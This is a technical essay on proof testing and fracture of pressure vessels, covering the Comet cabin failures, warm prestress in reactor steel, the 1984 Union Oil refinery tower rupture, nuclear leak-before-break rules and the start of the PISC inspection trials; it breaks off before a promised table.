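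NASA has since cut up surplus vessels and measured T₀ for their steels. Some steels varied so much from batch to batch that Shelton recommends collecting data on each vessel wherever possible. Assuming that every vessel's steel is as bad as the worst batch would be safe but could unnecessarily restrict the use of sound vessels.

Toughness in the brittle range varies widely even within one piece of steel, because cleavage starts at the weakest spot along the crack front. Under ASTM E1921, nine out of ten specimens 25 mm thick should have a toughness between about 62 and 136 MPa√m at T₀. A longer crack front is more likely to meet a weak spot, so toughness falls as the crack grows. If the front grows from 25 to 50 mm, the median falls from 100 to about 87 MPa√m. The toughnesses in the test and in later service therefore no longer cancel if the crack has grown in between, even at the same temperature.

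Kirby, Riha and colleagues built this effect into a calculation for the welds that run around the vessels, described in *A Critical Initial Flaw Size Analysis Approach for Cleavage Fracture*. It finds the starting crack that would just reach the critical size at the end of a set schedule of loads, which covers 40 years in NASA's assessments. Because the toughness depends on the length of the crack front, the program has to try different starting cracks until it finds the right one. NASA has run the calculation on three example vessels for a range of temperatures and pressures, and its inspectors use the results to decide how small a flaw they must be able to find.

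## The Comet cabin and warm-prestress experiments: what the test does to the metal

A proof test can permanently change a vessel that passes it. The most heavily stressed spots may yield during the test, and afterwards they carry a different stress at working pressure. This can make the vessel last longer or fail sooner. In the 1950s, the longer life that a proof test can give helped to mislead the makers of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service.

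### The Comet's cabin tests

An airliner's cabin is a thin-walled pressure vessel that goes through one pressure cycle per flight. At cruising height, the Comet's cabin pressure was 8.25 psi above the pressure outside, a difference about 50% greater than in other airliners. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent distortion, and to be strong enough for twice the working pressure. De Havilland designed for 2.5 times the working pressure and tested to twice. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company and the Air Registration Board, which wrote the rules, believed that a cabin undamaged by such a test would not fail from fatigue in service.

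De Havilland first overloaded the front 26 feet of a cabin between 20 and 30 times (the inquiry gives both figures), to as much as twice the working pressure. It also pressurised the section about 2,000 times to slightly above working pressure. In 1953, when engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, the company put the same section through about 16,000 more cycles. The skin failed at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles in all. De Havilland wanted each Comet to last 10,000 flights, and none had made more than about 800, so the margin seemed ample.

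On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The designers still trusted their fatigue test, and Comets returned to service in March. On 8 April G-ALYY crashed near Naples after 900 flights, killing 21.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank of water. Its engineers pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights and bent the wings to imitate gusts. About once every 1,000 flights, they raised the pressure to 1.33 times the working value. The cabin burst from a fatigue crack at the corner of a window after 3,060 flights, including 1,230 real ones. Wreckage from the Elba crash showed the same kind of failure. Very little came up from the Naples crash, but the same explanation seemed to fit.

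### How the overload protected the window corners

Measurements on G-ALYU put the stress at the edge of a window corner at about 43,000 psi at working pressure. At twice that pressure, a purely elastic skin would have reached 86,000 psi there, well above the alloy's breaking strength of about 65,000 psi. De Havilland's test section had survived twice the working pressure, so the company at first thought the measurements were wrong.

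The inquiry's explanation was that the alloy is ductile. At high pressure the corner yielded and stretched slightly, while most of the skin around it stayed elastic. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin returned to its original size and put the stretched corner into compression. The next pressurisation had to cancel this compression before it could pull the corner into tension.

A simplified estimate of the effect's size assumes that the alloy yields at 50,000 psi and does not harden.

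| Highest pressure so far | Stress in the corner at that pressure | Stress left with no pressure | Stress at working pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working pressure | 43,000 psi | 0 | 43,000 psi |
| 1.33 times working pressure | 50,000 psi | −7,000 psi | 36,000 psi |
| Twice working pressure | 50,000 psi | −36,000 psi | 7,000 psi |

After the largest overload, the stress still changes by 43,000 psi on every flight, but mostly in compression. A crack grows little while compression holds it shut. The aircraft in service had not gone through this overload, so the test section no longer represented them.

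Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, knew that the overloads might lengthen the section's life, but thought 18,000 cycles were enough for the fleet's immediate future even so. The inquiry considered this reasonable, given what engineers knew at the time.

### How much the overload explains

The inquiry called the overload at least a partial explanation. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have changed the stress around them. Nominally identical structures under high stress can also differ by a factor of nine or more in how many cycles they last. Chance alone could explain why the test section lasted six times as long as G-ALYU, but it lasted 20 times as long as G-ALYY.

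A later experiment suggests that how the engineers loaded the cabins also mattered. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, describe a test on another Comet, G-ALYR, with no wing loads and a cabin pressure that never exceeded the working pressure. A forward escape hatch, the part that had failed first in G-ALYU, failed after 11,246 cycles. It lasted nearly four times as long as the hatch in G-ALYU, even though it had no test overload to protect it. The overloaded section lasted only 1.6 times as long again.

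With one cabin of each kind, nobody can separate the effects of overload, loading method and chance. The overload may well account for less than the full difference between 18,000 and 3,060. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that fatigue tests, as usually simplified, tend to overestimate an aircraft's life in service.

The Air Registration Board decided that makers of new aircraft types would probably have to provide at least two airframes, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. The inquiry noted that others had suggested an alternative, overloading every aircraft in the same way to give them all the protective compression, but it saw dangers in this.

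### The proof test that G-ALYP passed

G-ALYP had passed a proof test two months before it broke up. After a door repair in November 1953, engineers tested the cabin at 1.33 times its working pressure. The aircraft then flew another 474 hours over roughly 170 flights.

The inverse-square relation shows how little this test could guarantee. In G-ALYR, several cracks became critical when they were about 3 inches long. The longest crack that could survive a test at 1.33 times the working pressure is 56% of that, or 1.7 inches, so it would need to grow only 1.3 inches more to become critical. Cracks in G-ALYR at first grew about an inch in 500 cycles, while a crack in G-ALYU, under more realistic loads, grew two to six times as fast. At those faster rates, a crack would grow 1.3 inches in only about 110 to 330 flights. This is a rough estimate for a different part of the cabin, but it is consistent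 with what happened.

NASA and the FAA, the American aviation regulator, later considered proof testing ageing airliners for cracks at rows of rivet holes. According to *Evaluation of the concept of pressure proof testing fuselage structures*, they decided against it partly because one test guarantees only a limited life, so airlines would have to keep repeating it.

### Warm prestress: why a warm load strengthens cold steel

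An overload can also protect a crack in steel that is tough when warm and brittle when cold. In warm prestress, someone loads the cracked steel while it is above its transition temperature. When it is later cold, it takes a higher K to break it than its ordinary cold toughness would suggest. Bolinder, Eriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Warm Pre-Stressing mechanisms*, a study for Sweden's nuclear regulator, explain how this happens:

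1. During the warm load, the metal at the crack tip yields and hardens, and the sharp tip becomes rounded, or blunted. This lowers the peak stress there. Small hard particles near the tip break or come loose, leaving rounded holes that cannot start a brittle crack later.
2. If the load then comes off, the surrounding elastic metal squeezes the stretched zone, as it did at the Comet's window corners. Blumenauer and Krempe (2001), in *Investigation of the Warm Prestress Effect*, used X-rays to map this compression and found that it had the shape of a butterfly.
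3. Cooling raises the yield strength. In a crack loaded for the first time when cold, the stress near the tip would climb very high before the metal yielded. In a crack already loaded warm, yielding has limited the stress, and cooling alone does not raise it. Brittle fracture normally needs the stress at some weak particle to rise further.

The benefit depends on the order of events. In a load-cool-fracture experiment, the load stays on during cooling and then rises until the specimen breaks. In a load-unload-cool-fracture experiment, the load comes off before cooling, and the specimen breaks when the experimenters load it again. Moinereau and Bezdikian (2008), in *Structural Margin Improvements in Age-embrittled RPVs with Load History Effects*, give a formula by the researcher K. Wallin for both cases. When the warm K is higher than the cold toughness, it becomes

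K at fracture, load kept on = warm K + 0.15 × cold toughness

K at fracture, load fully removed = √(warm K × cold toughness) + 0.15 × cold toughness

Steel loaded warm to a K of 100 MPa√m would break cold at 106 MPa√m if the load stayed on during cooling and at 69 MPa√m if the load was removed first, both well above the steel's cold toughness of 40 MPa√m.

A hydrostatic test ends with the load fully removed, so the second formula applies. Using it changes a result from the previous section, where a vessel with a crack 40 mm deep passed a test in warm water but then broke at working pressure in the cold. K was 80 in the test and the cold toughness was 45, so the vessel's resistance by this formula is 67. K at working pressure is 53, so the vessel should hold.

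### Separating the causes

Bolinder and colleagues loaded cracked specimens at room temperature, unloaded them, then cooled them to −150°C and broke them. They heated one group at 620°C for four and a half hours before cooling it, which removed most of the compression but left the blunted crack tips and broken particles. They also machined blunt notches in specimens that had no warm load.

| Specimens | Median load at fracture |
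|---|---|
| Sharp crack, no warm load | 24.0 kN |
| Machined blunt notch, no warm load | 31.8 kN |
| Warm load to K = 155 MPa√m, then heat treatment | 37.4 kN |
| Warm load to K = 155 MPa√m, no heat treatment | 51.8 kN |

The warm load more than doubled the strength, and heating removed about half of the gain. Compression is therefore the largest single cause of the gain when the load is removed before cooling. The heated specimens were still stronger than those with machined notches, although their crack tips were sharper. Bolinder and colleagues took this as evidence that the broken particles matter. Under a microscope, they found that the warm load had left holes near the crack tips.

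A European project described by Moinereau and Bezdikian tested a larger piece, a steel cylinder 160 mm across with a wall 40 mm thick, under conditions like those in a reactor accident. A crack about 15 mm deep ran all the way round the inside, and heat treatment had made the steel about as brittle as that of an old reactor vessel. The experimenters warmed the cylinder over about 30 hours and loaded it to a K of 78 MPa√m, then chilled it from the inside while K fell. K exceeded the steel's toughness during the cooling, but the cylinder did not break. They pulled it at room temperature until it broke at a K of 84 MPa√m, 1.62 times the steel's ordinary toughness.

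### The rule for reactor vessels

This experiment imitated an accident in which cold water pours into a hot reactor vessel that is still under pressure. The inner surface tends to shrink as it cools, which raises K for any crack there. K later falls as the temperature evens out through the wall, but the steel keeps getting colder and less tough, so K can first exceed the toughness after K has peaked.

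A traditional assessment would count this as a failure. Under the warm-prestress rule, a crack does not start to run while K is falling, so the analyst checks for fracture only while K is rising. The rule could allow an ageing reactor that fails the traditional assessment to stay in service.

Codes differ on when engineers may use the rule. In 2008, according to Moinereau and Bezdikian, the American code accepted it for very unlikely accidents in which K only falls after its peak. The German rules accepted it whenever K was constant or falling, and the British regulator had accepted safety cases based on it. The French codes did not include it. The project recommended using it for falling or constant K with no extra safety margin. If K rises again later, the steel is still stronger than expected from its ordinary toughness. How much stronger depends on the details of the loading, so the project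 advised working it out case by case.

The evidence for the rule is good when K is falling. Macdonald, Embley and colleagues, in *Analysis of Warm Prestress Data*, combined results from 119 specimens of pressure vessel steel. None broke while K was falling, and breaking them took at least 7% additional loading. The evidence is weaker when K is constant. Bolinder and colleagues cite experiments in which some specimens broke during cooling under a load that was meant to stay constant, and others in which specimens survived a rising load. They conclude that the margin is unknown. An analyst who relies on constant K should therefore check that small fluctuations could not raise K.

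### What cancels the benefit

The protection applies to the crack as it was during the warm load. If the crack later grows out of the small zone that yielded, its tip reaches metal that did not yield. The British assessment procedure R6 therefore requires any growth to be much smaller than this zone. In the example with the 40 mm crack, the zone would be only a few millimetres deep. A warm proof test might protect a vessel during its first cold start-up, but the owner can't count on that protection after years of fatigue or corrosion.

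If the first load squeezes the crack shut and the next one pulls it open, the steel may break at less than its ordinary toughness, because the first load leaves tension at the crack tip that adds to the tension from the second.

Strain ageing could offset the gain in some steels, because carbon and nitrogen atoms slowly move through metal that has yielded and make it harder and more brittle. Macdonald and colleagues included five strain-aged specimens, and all of them still broke above the ordinary toughness, but five specimens are too few to show that this holds for every steel.

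### Tearing and pressure reversals

In the cylinder experiment, the warm load was low enough that the crack did not tear. Macdonald and colleagues also limited their formulas to cases without tearing. When a crack tears, as it did in the pipe experiment in the first section, the test leaves the vessel with a larger crack.

Unloading can do further harm. The metal around the crack springs back and forces the stretched metal at the tip to yield in the opposite direction. The next pressurisation stretches it again, and because it has already used up much of its ductility, it may tear at a pressure it survived before, which can cause a pressure reversal. If a pipe survives 1,000 psi and then bursts at 970 psi, the reversal is 3%.

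In the pipeline records that Kiefner and Maxey describe, reversals became about eight times rarer with each extra percentage point in size. If that trend continued, no one should ever see a 20% reversal, but Kiefner and Maxey know of one of 62%, so the trend can't hold for every pipe. Small reversals are common enough to plan for, but their frequency is a poor predictor of the risk of very large ones, which may involve unusually bad flaws or brittle metal.

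A crack can also grow while the testers hold the pressure, by an amount that depends on the metal and the fluid. In the steel vessel from the Air Force handbook, stress corrosion at a K of 75 to 80 ksi√in would deepen a crack by only about 0.00004 inch in an hour, which is negligible beside a screened crack of 0.20 inch. Growth would be faster closer to failure. In Apollo's titanium alloy, methanol could break a cracked specimen within hours.

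### When an overload leaves tension behind

The Comet's window corners gained protection because they yielded in tension. Elsewhere in a structure, bending may compress a spot as the pressure rises. If that spot yields, it ends up too short for its surroundings, which pull it into tension when the pressure is released. Chell and colleagues warn that this can happen where compression from manufacture adds to compression from the test.

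Suppose welding has left a spot with 150 MPa of compression, which helps hold any crack closed. The test would add another 300 MPa of compression if the metal stayed elastic, but the metal yields at 250 MPa, so the compression stops there. Releasing the pressure changes the stress by 300 MPa in the other direction and leaves 50 MPa of tension. A crack at that spot is now under tension when the vessel is empty. Service pressure still pushes the spot towards compression, so the danger may be greatest when the pressure is low. A corrosive fluid could attack the crack while the vessel stands idle.

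A proof test can therefore improve one part of a vessel and harm another. To find out which parts it will improve and which it will harm, an analyst needs to know the stresses left by manufacture as well as those from pressure, and calculate where each part yields.

### One test cycle or several?

The rocket engine maker Rocketdyne had fewer failures in service after testing ductile parts through several proof-test cycles. This seems odd, because each extra cycle can enlarge the cracks in every part that survives.

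A worst-case calculation shows no advantage in running five proof cycles instead of one. In either case, the largest crack that could remain is one that stopped just short of breaking the part. The extra cycles therefore don't extend the guaranteed life, and smaller cracks grow during them.

The benefit can appear only when the analyst counts how many parts have cracks of each size. Large cracks tear quickly, so a few more cycles break many of the parts that barely survived the first, while smaller cracks grow much less. The table uses invented figures for two batches of parts, on the assumption that large cracks would cause failures in service but medium ones would not.

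| | Batch with few medium cracks | Batch with many medium cracks |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with large cracks after one cycle | 10 | 10 |
| Parts with medium cracks after one cycle | 30 | 300 |
| Parts with large cracks that four more cycles break | 8 | 8 |
| Medium cracks that become large | 1 | 10 |
| Parts with large cracks after five cycles | 3 | 12 |

The extra cycles remove most of the dangerous parts from the first batch, but in the second they create more dangerous parts than they remove. Rocketdyne's good results could therefore be real and still not apply to another maker's parts, or even to its own parts after it changes its welding process.

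In 1994 Chell and colleagues still listed the relative merits of single and multiple cycles as an open issue, and NASA was paying for a separate project to compare them. One difficulty was that cracks in these tests grow by fatigue and tearing together, and nobody knew how this affected the metal's toughness afterwards. An analyst could therefore estimate how many bad parts the extra cycles would remove, but not how much they would weaken the rest.

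## The 1984 Chicago refinery rupture and the argument that vessels leak before they break

A vessel can pass its proof test and still break years later, well below the test pressure, if new cracks form and its steel becomes less tough in service. Both happened to a tower that ruptured at Union Oil's Chicago refinery on 23 July 1984. The explosion and fire killed 17 people. Engineers often count on a leak to warn them of a growing crack in time to act, but this tower had leaked for only about a quarter of an hour when it broke.

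### The tower and its repair

The tower was an amine absorber. Liquid propane and butane rose through it while an amine solution ran down and removed their hydrogen sulphide. *Examination of a Pressure Vessel That Ruptured at the Chicago Refinery* (McHenry, Shives and colleagues, 1986), a US National Bureau of Standards report, describes a steel cylinder 18.8 metres high and 2.6 metres across, with walls 25 mm thick. The tower was built to the ASME code in 1968 for a design pressure of 230 psi (1.6 MPa). It went into service in 1970 and normally ran at 200 psi.

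Union Oil shut the tower down every two years to inspect it. In 1972 inspectors found blisters in the second ring of plate from the bottom. In 1974 contractors replaced the whole ring, welding in three curved plates while the tower stood in place. The ring below was blistering too, so in 1976 the company lined most of it with Monel, a corrosion-resistant alloy of nickel and copper.

In the 1974 repair, the first contractor's welding was so poor that a second contractor had to remove it and start again, according to OSHRC's *Union Oil Company of California, Chicago Refinery*, a decision by the commission that rules on disputed workplace safety citations. The company then inspected the new welds visually, X-rayed them, and tested the tower hydrostatically at 345 psi, which was 1.5 times the design pressure and 1.7 times the normal operating pressure. The tower then went back into service.

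Nobody measured the hardness of the repair welds, then or later, although the company owned a portable hardness tester. The engineer in charge of inspection had known since the 1960s that hard welds may crack where steel can absorb hydrogen.

### How hydrogen cracked the weld

Welding heats a narrow strip of plate, called the heat-affected zone, on each side of the joint. If the cold plate around it draws the heat away too fast, the strip turns into martensite, a hard and brittle form of steel. Welders can prevent this by warming the plate beforehand, or soften the strip by reheating it afterwards.

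The contractors took neither step. Writing for the Illinois boiler inspectors, Schmeilski (1986) points out in *Factors Affecting Inservice Cracking of Weld Zone in Corrosive Service* that the ASME code did not require either for this steel at a thickness of one inch or less. Steel with a hardness of up to 22 on the Rockwell C scale resists cracking even when it absorbs a lot of hydrogen. The plate was below 20, but the heat-affected zone reached 45.

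The hydrogen came from corrosion. When hydrogen sulphide attacks wet steel, it releases single hydrogen atoms, which are small enough to move through the metal. Most escape through the wall. Some collect at specks of foreign material in the steel and join into molecules, which are too large to escape. The pressure of the trapped gas splits the steel, and a split near the surface swells into a blister. In hard steel, hydrogen atoms also gather where the stress is highest, such as at the tip of a crack, and help the crack grow.

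McHenry and colleagues found signs of both processes. The cracks had started on the inner surface, in the hard strip beside the welds that joined the new ring to the old ones. They ran straight for 1 or 2 mm, then reached softer steel and zigzagged outwards as trapped hydrogen split the metal ahead of them. A magnetic inspection of the wreckage showed several hundred cracks near these welds but few near the original ones.

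Four large cracks below the new ring together covered at least a third of the tower's circumference. The worst was 800 mm long and almost uniform in depth. Once it had grown through 90 to 95% of the wall, the remaining steel tore and the tower began to leak.

The 1974 hydrostatic test could not have exposed these cracks, because they formed in service. Repeating it at the last inspection, in April 1984, would probably have made little difference. A long crack of even depth breaks through when the stress in the remaining strip reaches the tensile strength, so

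depth at which it leaks / wall thickness = 1 − (stress / tensile strength)

The crack ran around the tower, so tension along the axis pulled it open. At operating pressure, this tension was only 35 MPa. With a tensile strength of 500 MPa, the remaining strip of wall would tear and leak when the crack was 93% of the way through. In a test at 345 psi, the stress would have been 60 MPa, and the crack would have leaked at 88%. The test would have missed any shallower crack, and one just under that limit needed to grow only 1.3 mm more to leak in service. Hydrogen may have made the strip tear sooner, but that would apply at both pressures.

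The company's own inspection missed the cracks because it sent ultrasound straight through the wall to measure thickness, which is a poor way to find a crack that runs at right angles to the surface. Every reading in April 1984 was above the nominal thickness. According to OSHRC, the company had the equipment to look for surface cracks with dye or magnetic particles but never used it on this tower after the repair.

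Other refineries had the same problem. *Potentially Hazardous Amine Absorber Pressure Vessels Used in Refinery Processing* (Miles, 1986), a memorandum to OSHA's regional offices, gives early results from an industry survey in which about 60% of 24 amine absorbers had cracks. Inspections after the accident led refiners to replace a significant number of vessels, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Ways to Deal With Wet H2S Cracking Revealed by Study*. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Romeoville Incident Summary* recommends heat treatment after welding for all equipment that handles this kind of amine.

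### Why the tower broke at a tenth of its strength

A stress of 35 MPa is less than a tenth of what the steel could bear if it had no crack. To find out whether an 800 mm crack could explain the rupture, McHenry and colleagues used the crack tip opening displacement, which is how far the two faces of a crack move apart at its tip. Engineers use this measure for tough steel, where K alone is less reliable. Each steel has a critical opening at which it fractures, just as it has a critical K.

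| | Crack tip opening |
|---|---|
| 800 mm crack in the tower at operating pressure (calculated) | 0.064 mm |
| Fracture of steel from the tower, tested in air | 0.17 mm or more |
| Fracture in amine solution with hydrogen sulphide | 0.19 and 0.24 mm |
| Fracture after several days of absorbing hydrogen | 0.064 to 0.096 mm |

The first tests, in air, wrongly implied that the tower should have leaked without breaking, because it could hold an 800 mm crack right through its wall with an opening less than half the critical value. Tests in amine solution led to the same conclusion. The team then soaked specimens in acidic salt water for four to five days so that they absorbed hydrogen, and the critical opening fell by 44 to 62%. Because the opening rises with the square of K, this is equivalent to a 25 to 39% fall in fracture toughness.

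The lowest result equals the calculated opening in the tower. The close agreement is partly luck, since hydrogen had probably escaped from the wreckage before the tests and nobody could tell how much hydrogen the wall had contained when it broke. But a large loss of toughness is needed to explain the rupture. McHenry and colleagues concluded that errors in the stress or the crack size could not account for a 2.6-fold gap.

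The cracks were new and hydrogen had made the steel much less tough, so the test pressure and the tower's fatigue life were irrelevant to when it would fail.

### Fifteen minutes of warning

The idea that a vessel will give warning by leaking is called leak-before-break. It depends on four conditions:

1. The crack goes through the wall while it is still short.
2. The vessel can hold its pressure with the crack right through the wall.
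3. The leak is large enough to detect.
4. There is time to bring the pressure down before the crack grows long enough to break the vessel.

The second condition is easy to overlook. The steel vessel in the Air Force handbook, for example, would burst as soon as its crack reached the far side of the wall.

At the refinery, only the third condition held. Workers saw a plume of vapour about 6 metres long. According to OSHRC, the crack was 6 to 9 inches long when the operator first saw it. The leak blocked the ladder to the relief valve at the top of the tower, so the operator sent for steam hoses and a portable ladder to reach the valves that would isolate it. The portable ladder was too short for him to get a good grip, and he could not work any of the four valves, although McHenry and colleagues report that he partly closed one. By then the crack was 1½ to 2 feet long. He told his supervisor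 that they would have to shut down the whole unit, which would take 30 to 45 minutes. The tower broke almost immediately afterwards, about 15 minutes after the alarm, and its upper 14 metres landed about a kilometre away.

The first condition failed because the crack was 32 times as long as the wall was thick. McHenry and colleagues estimated from photographs of the broken surface that the leak began when about 250 mm of the strip tore. At operating pressure, a crack of that length in an otherwise sound wall would have opened by at most 0.02 mm at its tip, and even the embrittled steel did not start to tear until 0.032 mm. The leak should therefore have been stable, and the crew might have had time to shut the unit down. But only a thin strip of steel remained at each end of the opening, and it kept tearing until the opening was 800 mm long.

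The second condition then failed because of the hydrogen. If the steel had kept a critical opening of 0.17 mm, the tower would probably have gone on leaking without breaking apart. That would still have been very dangerous, because the leaking fluid was propane and butane. A leak of flammable or poisonous fluid can be an accident in itself, unlike a leak of water, which gives a warning and does little harm.

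Heat treatment after welding makes the second condition easier to meet, because it relieves the tension that welding leaves in the metal. Smith, in *An Analysis of a 100 te Storage Vessel*, calculated critical crack sizes for a tank that holds 100 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas. One method gave 92 mm for weld metal after stress relief and 25 mm without it. Smith concluded that a stress-relieved tank should leak before any major failure.

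### A large vessel that leaked

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee tested the leak-before-break idea on V-7, a steel vessel 990 mm across. Its wall was 152 mm thick, almost as thick as those of some reactor vessels. The experimenters made a flaw 457 mm long and about 135 mm deep in the outer surface, leaving about 17 mm of steel behind it. They then heated the vessel to 91°C and raised the pressure hydraulically until it failed.

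*Test of 6-In.-Thick Pressure Vessels. Series 3* (Merkle, Robinson and colleagues, 1976) reports that the strip behind the flaw tore at a pressure of 147 MPa, and the escaping fluid ended the test. The average hoop stress at that pressure was about 330 MPa, more than nine times the stress that broke the Union Oil tower. The vessel did not burst, and the flaw did not grow longer. Calculations and tests on small steel models had predicted this result.

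V-7 easily met the first two conditions because its flaw was only three times as long as the wall was thick and its steel was warm and tough. The vessel also held an ordinary liquid, which loses its pressure through a small leak, whereas the propane and butane in the Union Oil tower would have boiled as they escaped and kept the pressure up for longer.

The experiment also raised a difficulty for the third condition. When the pressure fell, the torn strip closed so tightly that the vessel held about 129 MPa without leaking. An inspector who looks for leaks at reduced pressure might therefore miss a crack that goes right through the wall.

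### The American rule for nuclear piping

The most detailed leak-before-break rules apply to pipes in nuclear power stations. Designers once had to assume that a high-pressure pipe could snap in two and release water from both ends, called a double-ended guillotine break. The broken ends would whip about, and jets of water and steam could damage nearby equipment. Some plants installed massive restraints and shields to protect against this. EPRI notes that they were very expensive and often made it harder to inspect the adjacent welds.

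The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to accept leak-before-break arguments for large, high-quality pipes in the mid-1980s, according to Scott, Olson and Wilkowski. In 1987 it changed its rules so that a plant's operator can leave out the restraints if they show that a break is extremely unlikely. The NRC's *Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* (2007) describes how its staff should check these arguments.

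The reviewer first considers whether the pipe is exposed to anything that would undermine the calculation:

- **Water hammer**, a sudden surge of pressure, must be very unlikely, since it could break a pipe at a load that the analysis does not include.
- **Creep**, the slow stretching of hot metal, is not a concern below 700°F (371°C) in ordinary steels and 800°F (427°C) in austenitic stainless steels.
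- **Erosion and corrosion** must not be able to thin the wall enough to break it.
- **Stress corrosion** must not be a potential source of rupture. If the material is susceptible, the plant needs two separate remedies, such as a change in water chemistry and a treatment that reduces the tension in the weld.
- **Fatigue** must be unlikely, and the pipe must have no history of fatigue cracks. The plant has to rule out vibration and repeated heating and cooling where hot and cold water meet.
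- **Brittle cleavage** must be impossible over the full range of operating temperatures.
- **Outside causes**, such as flying debris or the failure of a support, must be negligible.

If the pipe passes, the analyst assumes that it has a crack right through the wall, at the place with the worst combination of stress and material. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Choose a crack long enough to leak, in normal operation, at 10 times the smallest rate that the plant's instruments can detect.
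2. Find the critical crack length under normal loads plus those of the strongest earthquake in the plant's design. It must be at least twice the length of the leaking crack.
3. Show that the leaking crack stays stable at 1.4 times those combined loads. The analyst may use 1.0 instead if the loads have been added as though they all acted in the same direction.

If the instruments can detect a leak of 1 gallon a minute, and a 4-inch crack would leak 10 gallons a minute, the pipe must be able to withstand an earthquake with a crack twice that long, 8 inches. The factor of 10 between the leak rates allows for errors in the predicted rate and the instruments, and for dirt that may plug the crack.

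In a brittle material, the margins of 2 on crack size and 1.4 on load would be nearly equivalent, because doubling the crack size raises K as much as multiplying the load by 1.41. A proof test at 1.4 times the working load leaves a similar margin, because the largest crack that could survive it is 51% of the critical size at the working load. Pipe steel is tough and usually yields before it breaks, so the two checks can give different answers and the rule requires both.

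The Union Oil tower would have failed the review before any of these calculations were made, because it had a known history of hydrogen damage. Calculations that assumed the toughness of hydrogen-free steel would have given false assurance.

The NRC accepts a leak-before-break case only for a whole piping system or a section between anchors, never for a single weld. If the case succeeds, the plant can remove restraints and shields, but under the 2007 procedure the containment building and the emergency cooling system must still be able to cope with a broken pipe.

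### Long, shallow cracks

The NRC's calculation starts with a crack that has already gone through the wall. Critics object that stress corrosion may break a pipe before any crack gets that far. Cracks can start at many points around the inside of a weld and join into one long, shallow crack. Tension left by welding can extend all around the pipe, and it may be high near the inner surface but lower deeper in the wall. Under this pattern of stress, a crack spreads around the pipe faster than it deepens.

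The formula for the strip behind a long crack shows that a pipe can break without leaking first. If a pipe has an axial stress of 100 MPa and its steel tears at 400 MPa, a crack of even depth around the whole circumference will break it in two when the crack is 75% of the way through the wall. No water escapes before then, so a more sensitive leak detector would not help. The Union Oil tower leaked before it broke because its cracks covered only part of the circumference and one was deeper than the rest.

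In nuclear plants, this concern centres on welds that join different metals. Many pressurised-water reactors have such welds made of nickel alloys 82 and 182, which can crack in the hot water of the reactor circuit. NRC researchers noted that some of these welds were in pipes already approved for leak-before-break, even though the approval procedure excludes pipes with active stress corrosion.

EPRI's *Application of xLPR to Small Diameter Piping Nozzles* concluded that rupture from a surface crack in small pipes "cannot be summarily dismissed", and that this challenges a basic assumption of the NRC's procedure. The calculated chance of rupture depended strongly on the pattern of tension left by welding. The conclusion is a serious concession because EPRI represents the industry that benefits from leak-before-break. But it applies to small pipes with susceptible welds, and does not show that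 large pipes of sound material are likely to break without leaking.

### Calculating the chance of a break

The NRC and EPRI developed a computer program for such cases called xLPR, short for Extremely Low Probability of Rupture, which is the standard that the NRC's rule sets. *Extremely Low Probability of Rupture Code* (Nellis and Magyar, 2026) describes it as a tool for analysing the risk of pipe failure in nuclear plants. The NRC is now working on a third version.

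A program of this kind simulates the life of a pipe many times. Each run draws values for stress, toughness and the speed of crack growth from the ranges engineers consider plausible. The program follows cracks as they start, grow and join, and records whether the pipe leaks and whether it breaks before anyone could have detected the leak. A long surface crack can therefore break the simulated pipe without leaking first, an outcome that the NRC's standard calculation does not allow for. If none of 100,000 independent runs ends in a break, the chance of a break is probably below about 3 in 100,000, provided the inputs are right.

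EPRI has used xLPR to estimate how often reactor pipes might break and how much time would pass between a detectable leak and a break. At the refinery, the crew needed at least twice as much time between the leak and the break as they had. In a nuclear plant, enough warning would let operators shut the reactor down, so the fuel would be producing less heat if the pipe then broke. EPRI submitted the study in 2024 and answered further questions from the NRC in August and October 2025. The NRC staff have since completed their review.

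The program does not always support the change a plant owner wants. EPRI (2026) reports an attempt to justify a longer inspection interval for all plants under a single rule. The attempt failed because the worst combination of conditions across the fleet did not meet the target. For seven plants, the analysis supported a six-year interval under conservative assumptions, and EPRI advised them to apply to the NRC individually.

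Some engineers now want to relax the rules for large pipes further. Idaho National Laboratory's *DEGB Technical Assessment* (2026) argues that operating experience, leak-before-break analysis and regular inspection make a complete break in a reactor's main coolant pipes extremely unlikely, even in an earthquake. It supports draft NRC guidance that would remove certain large breaks from the accidents a plant must be designed for. For a plant to use alternative emergency cooling rules, the NRC's *Plant-Specific Applicability of the Transition Break Size* requires evidence that the generic break size in those rules suits that plant.

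The case that large coolant pipes will leak before they break is fairly strong, because they have thick walls, carry water of controlled chemistry and have a long record of service. The main weakness of any such calculation is that the analyst may have left out a kind of damage. Running more simulations makes the answer more precise but does not correct a wrong input. If an analyst had taken the toughness of the Union Oil tower from the first tests, which were done in air, every simulated tower with an 800 mm crack would have leaked without breaking.

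## The PISC trials: can inspectors find the cracks that a proof test would?

Inspectors at Union Oil's refinery missed very large cracks because they used ultrasound only to measure wall thickness. To find cracks with ultrasound, an inspector moves a probe over the steel and sends pulses of high-frequency sound into it at an angle. A crack reflects some of the sound, and the delay before the echo returns shows how far away the crack is. When steel is so tough that a proof test reveals little about cracks, safety depends on how well inspectors find them. From the mid-1970s, an international programme called PISC measured inspectors' performance on thick reactor steel with planted flaws.

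### Three plates and six serious flaws

PISC began in 1974 under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the European Commission's research centre (Crutzen, Lemaitre and Fabbri, 1997, *From PISC to Risk Informed Inspection*). In the first trial, PISC I, teams inspected three thick welded plates. The standard procedure followed Section XI of the ASME code, which covers inspection of nuclear plants in service. Under this procedure, inspectors recorded an echo only if it was at least half as strong as a reference echo, normally from a hole drilled in a calibration block. Some teams also used their own procedures.

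Six of the flaws were serious enough to be rejected under the ASME rules. Bush's *Reliability of Nondestructive Examination* gives the probability of detection for each, which is the chance that an inspection found it.

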